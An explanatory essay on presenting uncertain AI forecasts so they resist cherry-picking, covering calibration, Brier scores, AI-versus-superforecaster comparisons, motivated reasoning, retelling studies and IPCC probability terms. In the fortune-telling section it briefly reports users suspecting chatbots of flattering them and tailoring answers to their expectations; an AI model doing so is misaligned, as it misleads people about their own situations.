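# Presenting uncertain AI forecasts so that users cannot easily cherry-pick them

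## AI forecasts, calibration and the ways a forecast can be misused

An AI forecast is a probability that an AI system gives for a future event, such as a 35% chance that house prices in a city will fall next year, or an 80% chance that the change in prices will be between two stated figures. Weather services and central banks have published such probabilities for decades, but anyone who wanted a careful probability for their own question used to need a team of skilled human forecasters. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that this took weeks and cost thousands of dollars. An AI system can now do it in minutes for a few dollars, and the best systems are about as accurate as the best human forecasters.

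Even a good forecast can be misused through cherry-picking, which means using only those parts of a forecast, or only those forecasts among several, that favour a preferred conclusion. Uncertain forecasts are easy to cherry-pick because an honest one gives some support to both sides. For example, a 35% chance of a fall is also a 65% chance of no fall, so people can support opposing conclusions by quoting different figures, even though both figures are correct. The problem is how to make such forecasts hard to cherry-pick without making them vaguer or harder to use.

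### From a question to a probability

Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, define the task in a way that fits nearly every system built on a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots). The system receives a query that specifies what to predict, the date or rule that will settle the outcome, and the form of the answer. It may use only information that existed before the forecast. It returns a predictive distribution, meaning a probability for every possible outcome. For a yes-or-no question, this is a single number. For a quantity such as a price, it is a curve from which a user can read an average, a range, or the chance of passing some threshold, so one forecast can yield any number of true statements.

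The query has to be precise, and making it precise involves choices. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander wanted to know whether a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections would succeed. That was too vague to forecast, so the question became how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Alexander put this to a system from the company FutureSearch. Within two minutes, the system had started three subagents (AI workers that each do part of the research) and read 16 websites. After five minutes and $8 in credits, it returned 7%, with a written explanation and 212 sources. A rival system from Preseen returned 8.8%. A human forecaster with a strong record gave 5–10%, depending on how one interpreted an ambiguity in the question's wording.

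Companies use those five minutes differently, and most don't publish the details. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes one system in full. The language model works in a loop of up to ten steps. At each step it chooses an action, such as a web search or a request for a data series, and rewrites a short summary that gives a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. When it has enough information, it submits a probability. Murphy runs the whole process five times from scratch and averages the answers.

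Murphy repeats the runs because their answers differ. In one bad case, a question from a forecasting tournament, all five runs began at 50% and then drifted apart as different searches found different evidence, until their standard deviation was 20 percentage points. Across questions from prediction markets (where people bet on events, and the price of a bet works as a probability), the typical standard deviation was about 3 points for one Google model when it kept the running summary and about 9 when it did not.

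A forecast's written rationale deserves as much attention as its probability. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI systems, has published the standard prompt for its own bots. The prompt supplies the question, the background, the exact criteria for settling it and a summary of the news. Before answering, the model must write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and two short scenarios, one ending in No and one in Yes. It then gives its rationale, followed by the probability on the last line. This is a sensible exercise for the forecaster, but it also means that every finished forecast contains a brief, plausible story for whichever outcome the reader wants.

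Cutting the rationale would remove the stories, but it would also make the forecast less useful. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, argues that decision makers can do little with the probability of one outcome on its own, because they need to know why it is likely and what would make it more or less so. That seems right, so a format that resists cherry-picking by leaving out nearly all of this information would not solve much.

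### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the events to which it gives a probability of 70% happen, and likewise for every other probability. If a system gives 70% to each of a hundred unrelated events and 71 occur, it is doing well, but if only 50 occur, it is overconfident. Because of chance, any count from about 61 to 79 would be unremarkable for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, so a check on calibration needs many forecasts.

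Nobody can therefore show that a single forecast is calibrated or miscalibrated. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year. AI did solve one, but this alone doesn't prove the forecast wrong, since one in twenty events given a 5% chance should happen. Alexander bases the case that forecasters misjudge AI progress on a run of misses, year after year, in which they always expected too little. Such a run is evidence of miscalibration.

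Early forecasting systems built on language models were poorly calibrated. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 test by Nel on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. The leading models in that test were systematically overconfident and mostly did worse than simply predicting the base rate, the share of such events that normally happen. In August 2026, De Neufville still listed occasional overconfidence among the flaws of much better systems.

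Forecasts can also be well calibrated without being informative. In the Metaculus tournament of spring 2026, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved No. Someone who gave each one a 33% chance of Yes would have been almost perfectly calibrated while knowing nothing about any of the questions. The usual aim, which Xu and colleagues take from the statistician Tilmann Gneiting, is therefore to make forecasts as sharp as possible (as concentrated on particular outcomes as the evidence permits) while keeping them calibrated.

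The Brier score captures both qualities in one figure. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over forecasts, and lower is better. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) provides an example. It was published by Good Judgment, a company that supplies forecasts from superforecasters, people identified as unusually accurate in research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Before the US Senate election in Iowa, the superforecasters gave the Democrat, Josh Turek, a 52% chance, while the prediction market Polymarket stood at 43%. Turek won, so the superforecasters' score on that race is (0.52 − 1)², or 0.23, and the market's is (0.43 − 1)², or 0.32. Over 16 races, the superforecasters averaged 0.086 and the market 0.101 if Mary Peltola won in Alaska, where the race was then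 too close to call, or 0.108 and 0.130 if she lost. That one result moves each average by more than the 0.015 gap between the two forecasters, which shows how much a single race can affect a comparison based on a small sample.

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster who knew nothing and answered 33% to every question in the Metaculus tournament would have scored about 0.22.

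The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule: its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. If they report 70%, they expect a score of 0.09 seven times in ten and 0.49 three times in ten, which averages 0.21. If they report 90% to sound decisive, the expected score worsens to 0.25. If they retreat to 50% to be safe, it is 0.25 again. In general, with a belief *q* and a report *p*, the expected score is

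*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

and the second term is the penalty for shading the truth in either direction. Plenty of reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the score were the plain distance between probability and outcome, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 from an honest 70% and 0.30 from a bold 100%, and would do best to exaggerate. Gneiting and Raftery worked out the general theory in 2007, as *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recounts.

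Developers can encourage a system to report its actual probability estimates by using a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, but the score doesn't cover the accompanying text. Two 35% forecasts of the same crash get the same Brier score even if one comes with a balanced paragraph and the other with a lurid account of it.

### How accurate the systems are now

The main public comparison between AI systems and superforecasters is ForecastBench, a running contest organised by the Forecasting Research Institute. In July 2026 the Institute published its finding under the title *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system came from Cassi AI. The one-sided p-value for the gap between it and the superforecasters was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in that direction about 41%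 of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The Institute considers these questions a better test of human-like skill than its other questions, which it generates automatically from data series and which suit a machine that can look everything up.

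Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports forecasting scores from the autumn on an index of 100 × (1 − the square root of the Brier score). Perfect foresight scores 100, and always answering 50% scores 50. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and general language models without special tuning a little over 61. All of these scores are closer to 50 than to 100. A score of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of roughly 0.097. Harford points out that a forecaster would get this score by giving a probability of 68.9% to each of a set of events that all then happened.

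Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the comparison, objected to the word "parity". Its *Not So Fast* says the superforecasters' predictions were collected in July 2024 from individuals who worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment's superforecasters normally work in teams that argue and revise, and teams outperform individuals. The Institute concedes the central point. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it uses a statistical adjustment to account for the difference between those questions and today's, which grows less reliable over time. It planned a new round for the autumn of 2026.

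Good Judgment also complained that AI systems copy market forecasts. Forecasts from one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. In a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, an AI system did as well as the market, but its rationales listed market trackers among its anchors. It is unclear how much today's top systems copy the market, but a reader who cites an AI forecast and a market price as independent confirmations may be citing the same source twice.

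Metaculus avoids the stale baseline because its professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots in the same season. In the spring round, the ten professionals could also see and discuss each other's forecasts, which partly addresses Good Judgment's complaint about people working alone. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability they gave the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave it. A gap of 0.26 points results when the professionals give the actual outcome 70% and the bots give it 69.8%. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20.03 points, equivalent to about 70% against 57%.

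A p-value of 0.935 does not prove that bots and professionals forecast equally well. In the spring round, when the professionals led by 1.25 points, the 95% confidence interval ran from a human lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. The result also applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 summer entrants trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, and humans took the top four places on the individual leaderboard. Still, Good Judgment had cited Metaculus as evidence that professionals beat the machines "by a large margin", and the Metaculus results no longer support that claim.

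On questions with clear answers that arrive within months, the best AI systems and the best human forecasters are now too close in skill to tell apart. It is less clear how much of this skill carries over to other kinds of question, especially conditional ones. The exact ranking hardly matters for presentation, because the forecasts are good enough to quote and people will quote them.

### One forecast and two kinds of reader

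In a constructed example, a user asks an AI system how much house prices in a certain city will change over the next year. The AI forecasts a roughly normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of +2% and a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points. The 80% prediction interval, which should contain the outcome with 80% probability, extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the mean, from about −4.7% to +8.7%. The distribution also implies a 35% chance that prices fall at all. The forecast matters both to owners, who hope for a rise, and to buyers, who hope for a fall.

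Suppose the system is perfectly calibrated, so that across a thousand cities with this same 35% forecast, prices fall in about 350. Suppose also that owners come away from the forecast believing that the chance of a fall is 20%, and buyers that it is 50%. The system is still perfectly calibrated, because calibration describes the forecasts and not what people take from them. The loss shows up only when the beliefs are scored. The system's 35% has an expected Brier score of 0.2275, while the owners' 20% and the buyers' 50% both score 0.25. An error of 15 points in either direction therefore removes the forecast's entire advantage over always answering 50%. The average belief of the two groups is still 35%, so a survey that reported only the pooled average would miss both errors.

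Owners and buyers can come to disagree more if they are selective about which forecast they obtain, which part of it they read, how they interpret that part, or what they remember or repeat.

Cherry-picking can begin before a buyer has read a forecast closely, while they are still obtaining one. A buyer who dislikes the first answer can ask again, rephrase the question, choose another price index or try another company's system. If a second system puts the mean at +1% and a third at +3%, with the same spread, the chance of a fall is 42% in one and 28% in the other. Alternative forecasts can also be easy to find. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) sets out political forecasts from three AI companies, with their reasoning, next to those of experts and of the Metaculus community. Publishing all of them is more honest than publishing one, but it also lets each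 reader choose the forecast they prefer. The chosen forecasts can be badly calibrated even if every forecast on offer is calibrated.

A reader may take in only part of a forecast. An owner can stop reading at "up to +8.7%" or "a 65% chance that prices do not fall". A buyer can stop at "as low as −4.7%" or at the paragraph of the rationale that describes a wave of forced sales. Each of these is an excerpt, a part of the forecast that someone can quote without the rest. Checking quotations for accuracy does little against cherry-picking because each excerpt is faithful to the original.

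Two people can read the same forecast differently without either making an arithmetical mistake. An owner may take a 35% chance of falling prices to mean that prices will probably hold up, while a buyer sees better than one chance in three and thinks it worth waiting for. Readers can also discount a forecast as a whole, and it is hard to tell whether they do so from judgment or wishful thinking. In the July essay, Alexander asked the two AI systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, a cause in which Alexander's movement had invested heavily. Alexander set aside their answers of 1% and 2.2%, arguing that such a treaty lay outside what the systems are good at. That was a reasonable argument, since AI experts have beaten superforecasters on AI before, but Alexander also admitted to rejecting the systems "the first time they really challenge my worldview".

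A forecast can also be distorted when readers recall it later or pass it on. In March, the owner recalls that "the AI had prices going up". The buyer writes to a sister that prices could drop by nearly 5%, which is true but omits that the forecast gave only a one in ten chance of a drop that large or larger. What each of them wishes for may affect what they recall and pass on. The sister can't correct for this because she has only the buyer's sentence, and she won't see a warning printed beside the original forecast unless the buyer copied it too.

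## How wishes affect what people read, remember and repeat

Owners and buyers may take different beliefs from the same forecast because they hope for different things. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning biased towards a conclusion the person wants to reach. This bias has limits, which depend partly on the material the person is reading.

### Kunda's account and its limit

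The standard account is Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which distinguishes two goals people can have when they reason. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer. Either goal affects which memories, beliefs and rules of thumb people use, and those with a directional goal tend to use the ones most likely to produce the answer they want.

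For example, students who want to believe they will do well may recall more of their past successes than their failures. They may also develop a theory about why their personality suits academic work. They don't notice that they have searched only part of their memory, or that they could have made a decent case for the opposite conclusion if they had wanted to believe it. Kunda says they maintain an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase from the psychologists Pyszczynski and Greenberg.

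People's need to feel objective also limits how far their wishes can sway their conclusions. In Kunda's account, people try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they can find the evidence for it. They often give up that conclusion when the evidence against it is strong.

The designer of a forecast can't change what owners and buyers hope for, but can make it harder for them to justify believing it. Vague wording makes it easy, because "some risk of a fall" fits almost any belief about house prices. Giving readers a lot of material to choose from, as the house-price forecast does, also makes it easy. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, a review by Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), reports that motivated reasoning seems particularly common when information is ambiguous and open to interpretation. Exact numbers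 leave less room for interpretation, but owners and buyers can still read the same 35% differently.

Kunda also reviews evidence that the goal of being accurate can reduce bias. In experiments by Philip Tetlock, people who expected to justify their judgments to others were less prone to some common errors, but only if they knew this before they saw the information. Telling them afterwards, just before they answered, made no difference. If this carries over to forecasts, a request to read carefully should go above the forecast. However, in another of Tetlock's experiments, people who expected to justify themselves gave more weight to irrelevant details, because they thought harder about everything.

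### Wishes and prior beliefs

Critics in the 1970s objected that people might reach convenient conclusions because those conclusions fitted what they already believed, not because they wanted them to be true. Every experiment of the time could be interpreted this way.

The house-price example shows how strong the objection is. Suppose that before seeing the forecast, the owner thinks there is a 5% chance that prices will fall, and the buyer thinks there is a 65% chance. If each gives the forecast of 35% the same weight as their own opinion, the owner ends up at 20% and the buyer at 50%. These are the same beliefs that looked like wishful reading earlier, but neither person's wishes affected how they read the forecast. Their estimates also moved closer together, from 60 points apart to 30.

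Differences in trust can have the same effect. Someone with good reason to expect a fall also has some reason to doubt a system that gives it a low probability, just as they would doubt a thermometer that showed 40°C in January. So a reader who judges unwelcome forecasts more harshly than welcome ones may be behaving sensibly.

A better format might correct a reading that a wish has distorted. But if readers disagree simply because they knew different things beforehand, a format that made them agree would make them ignore what they know.

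Hutmacher and colleagues think that prior beliefs and wishes usually act together to bias how people judge evidence. They describe a 2024 experiment in which Celniker and Ditto tried to measure the effect of each. Participants said whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, then judged the methods of a made-up study of that policy. Only some participants knew the study's results. The others couldn't favour the study for its conclusion, so comparing the two groups isolated the effect of knowing the results. Prior beliefs and wishes both contributed to the bias. But people may believe a policy works because they support it, or support it because they believe it works, so measuring belief and support separately doesn't fully separate their effects.

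Randomly assigning the stake better separates the effect of a wish from that of prior beliefs. An experimenter could toss a coin to decide whether each participant earns a bonus if prices rise or if they fall, then show everyone the same forecast. With enough participants, the two groups will have the same prior beliefs on average, so any systematic difference in what they take from the forecast must come from the stake. However, a small bonus creates a much weaker wish than a mortgage does. Some researchers argue that a wish distorts reasoning only to the extent that it involves a person's identity, in which case a bonus might have little effect. Hutmacher and colleagues regard this as an open question.

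### Reading vague predictions and difficult numbers

Fortune-telling is an extreme case of vague prediction, and many people in China now use chatbots for it. For *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,045 posts from the social networks RedNote and Weibo and interviewed 20 users. In a typical prompt, the user gave a date and time of birth and asked the model to act as a fortune-teller. The most common subjects were romance and work.

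Several interviewees found the answers vague, but people were good at giving them specific meanings. One responded to "pay attention to your kidneys" by resolving to go to bed earlier. Another, already inclined to stay in their current department, felt surer after getting an answer that agreed. The predictions rarely changed people's decisions, but sometimes changed when people acted on those decisions. Seventeen interviewees rated their confidence about an outcome before and after a session. Five gave the same rating both times, and the largest change was 30 points. The average change was 9.53 points, which seems to include the five whose ratings didn't change.

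In 36% of the posts, the writer was sceptical, often suspecting the model of saying nice things on purpose. Seventeen of the interviewees noticed that it fitted its answers to their tone and expectations, and some of them welcomed this.

Lin and colleagues explain the results partly by motivated reasoning and partly by the Barnum effect, in which a general statement feels personal because the reader fills it in from their own life. However, their interviews can't separate wishes from beliefs. One interviewee was strongly considering resigning and held off after the model advised against quitting in 2025. That advice matched the person's existing worries, and a worry is closer to a belief than to a wish. The study also had no comparison group that got precise predictions, so it can't show how much of the reinforcement came from vagueness. It does show that people readily fit an open-ended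 prediction to their own circumstances. Unlike "pay attention to your kidneys", a proper forecast has a rule for settling whether it came true, but the written rationale beside the forecast may be just as open-ended.

Exact figures can also leave room for bias if they are hard to work out. The best-known demonstration is a 2017 experiment on "motivated numeracy" by Dan Kahan and colleagues. Participants had to say what a table of four counts showed. For some, the table was about a rash and a skin cream, and for others it was about crime and a ban on carrying concealed handguns. On the gun question, people did better when the right answer suited their politics. The surprising claim was that people who were good with numbers showed more of this bias, as though they used their skill to get the answer they wanted.

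*Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) reviews the follow-up studies of both findings. Several found again that people do better when the right answer suits their beliefs. In one, 69.3% got the answer right when it suited their beliefs and 50.5% when it didn't. The stronger bias among numerate people mostly failed to replicate, although one study from 2022 may be an exception. Gustafsson and colleagues didn't find this stronger bias either.

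Their own version of the task, given to 974 people in Britain, shows why it is hard. Participants used a table about German towns to judge whether more generous rules on Muslim prayer rooms increased support for Islamic extremism. Support had risen in 181 of the towns with generous rules and fallen in 61. In towns that kept their old rules, it had risen in 87 and fallen in 17. Support therefore rose in a smaller share of the towns with generous rules (75%) than of the other towns (84%), but the large count of 181 can make generous rules look harmful.

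Gustafsson and colleagues compared people who scored very low and very high on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism. On first seeing the problem, 70.5% of low scorers were right when the correct answer was that generous rules reduced extremism, compared with 52.3% when the correct answer was that the rules increased it. High scorers showed the opposite pattern (30.6% and 53.7%), but the difference was not statistically significant. High scorers' accuracy also depended on the direction of the answer in the skin-cream problem, where nobody had an obvious stake, which counts against explaining the results by wishes alone.

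When participants saw the problem again with a written explanation of how to do the calculation, their accuracy improved but the bias shrank only slightly. They were also given the percentages, but in a block of text that Gustafsson and colleagues suspect many people skipped. In a second experiment, with 1,004 people, the percentages appeared in the table next to the counts, and the bias shrank substantially. Some of the improvement may be due to practice, since everyone was seeing the problem for a second time, but practice wouldn't explain why one aid reduced the bias so much more than the other.

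This fits Kunda's limit, because a table that states the answer makes a convenient mistake harder. It fits the rival account equally well, because people who don't want to do the calculation will guess from what they already believe. Under either account, forecasters should do the arithmetic themselves and put the result where readers are already looking.

### Good news, bad news and memory

If wishes affect how people take in a forecast, people should change their minds more after good news than after bad. Several experiments around 2011 found this, mostly with news about the participants themselves, such as their intelligence. Later results are mixed. Hutmacher and colleagues cite critics who argue that the pattern is a statistical artefact of the experiments' design, as well as a rebuttal. Several studies have found no difference between good and bad news, including one by Kai Barron on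 purely financial news, which is more like a forecast of house prices than news about one's intelligence is.

The evidence is stronger for what happens after people receive information. In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, Zimmermann (2019) gave students in Bonn a ten-question intelligence test and grouped each with nine earlier participants. The students estimated the chance that they ranked in the top half of their group. Each then learned whether they had beaten each of three randomly chosen group members. Beating at least two counted as good news. Some students gave a new estimate the same day and others a month later.

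Because opponents were chosen at random, two students with the same rank could get opposite news through luck alone. A difference in how they responded therefore can't come from a difference in ability or in any trait correlated with ability.

A month later, Zimmermann also asked separate groups of students how many of the three comparisons had gone in their favour. One group could earn 2 euros for a correct answer and another could earn 50 euros.

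| | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Change in estimate, same day | up 10.8 points | down 14.2 points |
| Change in estimate, one month later | up 11.1 points | down 3.8 points |
| Same, when students knew they would be asked again | up 12.8 points | down 15.8 points |
| Correct recall after a month, for 2 euros | 91% | 50% |
| Correct recall after a month, for 50 euros | 85% | 77% |

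Students took bad news seriously on the day they received it. In the raw figures, they seemed to react more strongly to it than to good news, but that difference disappears once Zimmermann adjusts for how much each student should have changed their beliefs under Bayes' rule, the formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. A month later, the effect of good news was intact, but about three-quarters of the effect of bad news had disappeared.

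About 20 minutes after hearing the news, all but one of the students in the 2-euro group remembered it correctly, so poor attention can't explain the gap in recall. The larger reward brought many of the memories back, so they had not vanished. Students who had received bad news were also more likely to say "I don't recall", even though that answer earned them nothing and a guess might have paid. Those who misremembered bad news tended to remember it as better than it was.

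Zimmermann tested whether prior beliefs could explain some of this better memory for good news by looking only at students who had been pessimistic from the start. Students might have drifted back to their usual high opinion of themselves, which then brought the good news to mind more easily. If memory followed prior beliefs, the pessimists should have remembered bad news better. They too remembered good news better, which is hard to explain unless wishes affect memory.

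Not every forecast is likely to produce effects this large. Hutmacher and colleagues cite an older meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, in which people remembered welcome information better, but the average effect was small and varied a lot. People sometimes have good reason to remember information they dislike, such as wanting to argue against it. An intelligence score is also unusually personal, and an owner probably minds a 35% chance of falling prices less than learning that they came ninth out of ten.

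A test of a forecast format that asks readers what they believe only straight after reading would miss the whole effect seen in this experiment. However, students who knew they would have to give an accurate estimate a month later retained the bad news. Readers who know they will need a forecast for a later decision may do the same.

### What survives retelling

The buyer's sister, who hears the forecast second-hand, depends on what the buyer chooses to tell her. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) studied this kind of retelling in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, using 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain read media articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, then talked about it with the second person, who talked with the third, and so on.

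Most of the content disappeared quickly. In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the next stage and three reached the end, all distorted. People also added seven new pieces, two of which survived to the end. Across all the chains, after heavy early losses, each remaining piece had about a 20% chance of being lost at every further step. At that rate, only a third would survive another five retellings. The chains also became less alike. On average, 53% of the information in one chain was missing from another at the start, and 87% was missing by the tenth person.

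When people in Moussaïd and colleagues' study passed on information about triclosan, they preserved the overall tone better than the facts. They were more likely to pass on warnings than reassurances, and they tended to shift the message towards their own view. Those who thought triclosan dangerous dropped more of the reassuring statements, while those who thought it safe tended to do the opposite. The correlation was only 0.25, so a speaker's view explained about 6% of the variation in how people altered the message. The study measured how dangerous people thought triclosan was, not what they hoped was true, so it is evidence about beliefs more than about wishes.

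Small shifts can add up, however, because each listener's opinion moves towards the message they hear, and that opinion then affects what they pass on. Moussaïd and colleagues built a computer model of this loop. In the model, a balanced message started among people who were already worried soon came to reflect their worry, and in the long run it had no effect on anyone's opinion. Even among people with no leaning, chance alterations could push the message to one extreme or the other.

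In *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025) tested what happens to forecasts when people pass them on, with more than 5,000 participants in all. Some participants listened to a one-minute economic forecast and retold it in a voice message. Others heard either the original or the retold version and said what they believed. The original forecasts varied in whether they predicted a rise or a fall, and in how reliable the speaker's confidence, credentials and evidence made them sound.

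Retelling preserved the prediction fairly well but removed almost all the signs of its reliability. Among people who heard the original forecasts, switching from a low forecast to a high one moved beliefs about the predicted outcome by 1.37 standard deviations. Among those who heard retold versions, it moved them by 0.88, about a third less. Switching from an unreliable forecast to a reliable one moved beliefs about its reliability by 1.18 standard deviations in the original and by 0.12 after retelling, about nine-tenths less. As a result, unreliable and reliable forecasts had about the same influence on people who heard them second-hand. In the revised paper, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2026) report that retelling loses more than twice as much information about reliability as about the claim itself, and that losing the reliability information makes listeners' later decisions substantially worse.

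The speakers in this experiment had no reason to favour either conclusion, and they earned money for passing the forecast on faithfully. People therefore drop hedges even when they have no wish to. Even among the longest tenth of the messages, which were about as long as the originals, fewer than 30% mentioned reliability. When asked afterwards, the speakers remembered how reliable the forecast had sounded and rated this as no less important than the prediction, but it hadn't come to mind while they were talking. When Graeber and colleagues put a reminder on the recording screen to mention both, the speakers no longer lost more of the information about reliability than of the prediction.

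People rarely get such a reminder in everyday conversation. Graeber and colleagues studied a large collection of recorded British English and found that people asking for information almost never ask how reliable it is. The sister is likely to ask what the AI said about house prices, but much less likely to ask how certain the forecast was.

Stating uncertainty in numbers doesn't solve the problem by itself. Graeber and colleagues repeated the experiment with forecasts that gave a percentage estimate and a percentage level of confidence, and the main results held. In the house-price forecast, the mean of +2% is the prediction and the 80% interval indicates its reliability, so even a neutral messenger would probably pass on the mean without the interval. A sentence such as "there is a 35% chance that prices fall" might work better, because the uncertainty is part of the claim and so is harder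 to omit. This is a guess, since the experiment stated the estimate and the confidence level separately.

AI systems now do some of the retelling, by summarising documents that people don't read in full. The cause that Graeber and colleagues identified may not apply to them, because they have the whole text available and don't have to recall it while speaking. But a summary written with the full text available can still omit qualifiers. In 2002, US intelligence agencies wrote an assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes that contained several qualifiers, but the executive summary left them out, according to a later RAND Corporation review that Graeber and colleagues cite.

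## Probability words and the IPCC likelihood scale

People usually express uncertainty in words. They call a fall in house prices "likely", "possible" or "a bit of a risk", and their listeners have to work out what probability they mean. Psychologists call such phrases verbal probabilities. The best-known attempt to give them fixed meanings comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The IPCC has good reason to worry about selective reading. Its 195 member governments have very different interests, and according to the IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a workshop briefing, they negotiate the summary of each report line by line.

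### The likelihood scale

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, give seven terms a numerical meaning.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

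IPCC authors may add three more terms where they help: "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). The boundaries are deliberately "fuzzy", so calling a 65% chance "likely" is not clearly a mistake.

The IPCC's likelihood bands overlap, so an outcome with a 99.5% chance is virtually certain, very likely and likely. A careful author would pick the narrowest term that fits, but the definitions don't require this, and "likely" on its own can mean anything from 66% to 100%.

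The IPCC defines "likely" as a probability of 66–100%, so two readers can follow the definition and still differ by up to 34 percentage points. Suppose scientists use the word for a probability of 66%, and a reader takes it to mean 83%, the middle of the range. Although that reading fits the IPCC's definition, the reader's expected Brier score is 0.253, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would get by always answering 50%.

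On this scale, the 35% chance of falling house prices counts as "about as likely as not". So does the 65% chance that prices don't fall, so neither the owner nor the buyer gets a useful quotation. But this depends on the exact number. If the chance of a fall were 32%, a fall would be "unlikely" and no fall would be "likely", so a change of three points would give the owner a much better quotation.

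US intelligence agencies use a different standard, ICD 203, which defines "likely" as 55–80% and "unlikely" as 20–45%. Under that standard, a fall is already "unlikely" in the original forecast. An owner who knows both scales can choose between them.

### The confidence scale

The IPCC uses a separate scale for confidence, meaning how sound the authors think a finding is. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then use their judgment of both to assign one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Confidence increases with evidence and agreement, but there is no formula, so two teams could assign different levels from the same pair of ratings. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report those two ratings and assign no confidence level.

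Confidence in this sense is not a probability. Someone can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against treating one as the other, but the two are easily confused in everyday English. This could easily happen with AI forecasts, since some systems, including Murphy's, give a confidence level next to the probability. If a system had high confidence in its 35% probability of a fall, a buyer could report that "the AI has high confidence in its forecast of a fall" and point to the phrase in the original.

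Even IPCC authors seem to find the scales hard to distinguish. *Confident likely or both*, an analysis of three IPCC special reports, describes criticism that authors applied the framework inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report and that the differences between its scales remain unclear.

Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that IPCC authors who have enough information give the full probability distribution or a range such as 90–95%, without any of the seven likelihood terms. By that standard, an AI forecast that already contains a probability does not need the scale.

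Two other parts of their advice apply to any kind of forecast. Authors should consider giving both sides of a risk, such as the chance of dying and the chance of surviving, because people interpret a 10% chance of death more negatively than a 90% chance of survival. They should also know that readers may interpret a likelihood word differently depending on how serious the outcome seems. An owner with a large mortgage and a tenant with savings may therefore take "unlikely" to mean different probabilities.

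The 2010 guidance still seems to apply to the Seventh Assessment Report, which the IPCC is now preparing. The February 2026 workshop briefing cites it as the basis for the panel's confidence statements, although the IPCC has not formally endorsed the briefing. The panel's general procedures are due for a review, and researchers have begun to suggest changes to the uncertainty framework. In January 2026, *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, by Miersch, Lamb and colleagues including Mastrandrea, proposed basing some confidence ratings on systematic reviews so that others could retrace the reasoning behind them. The proposal covers evidence about how well climate policies have worked, and wouldn't settle what "likely" means. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that in October governments failed for the sixth time to agree on a timeline for publishing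 the new reports.

### What readers think the words mean

A published scale helps only if readers use it. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked people to read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and assign a number to each probability word. Their answers differed significantly from the official meanings, even when they had access to the IPCC's guidelines. Budescu and colleagues proposed printing the numerical meaning beside each word, as in "likely (66–100%)".

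The same three researchers tested this dual format again in 2012, against words alone and words with a translation table. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that people's best estimates fell inside the official band 21% of the time with words alone, 19% with the table and 30% with the dual format. The table, which is how the IPCC normally explains its terms, made no useful difference.

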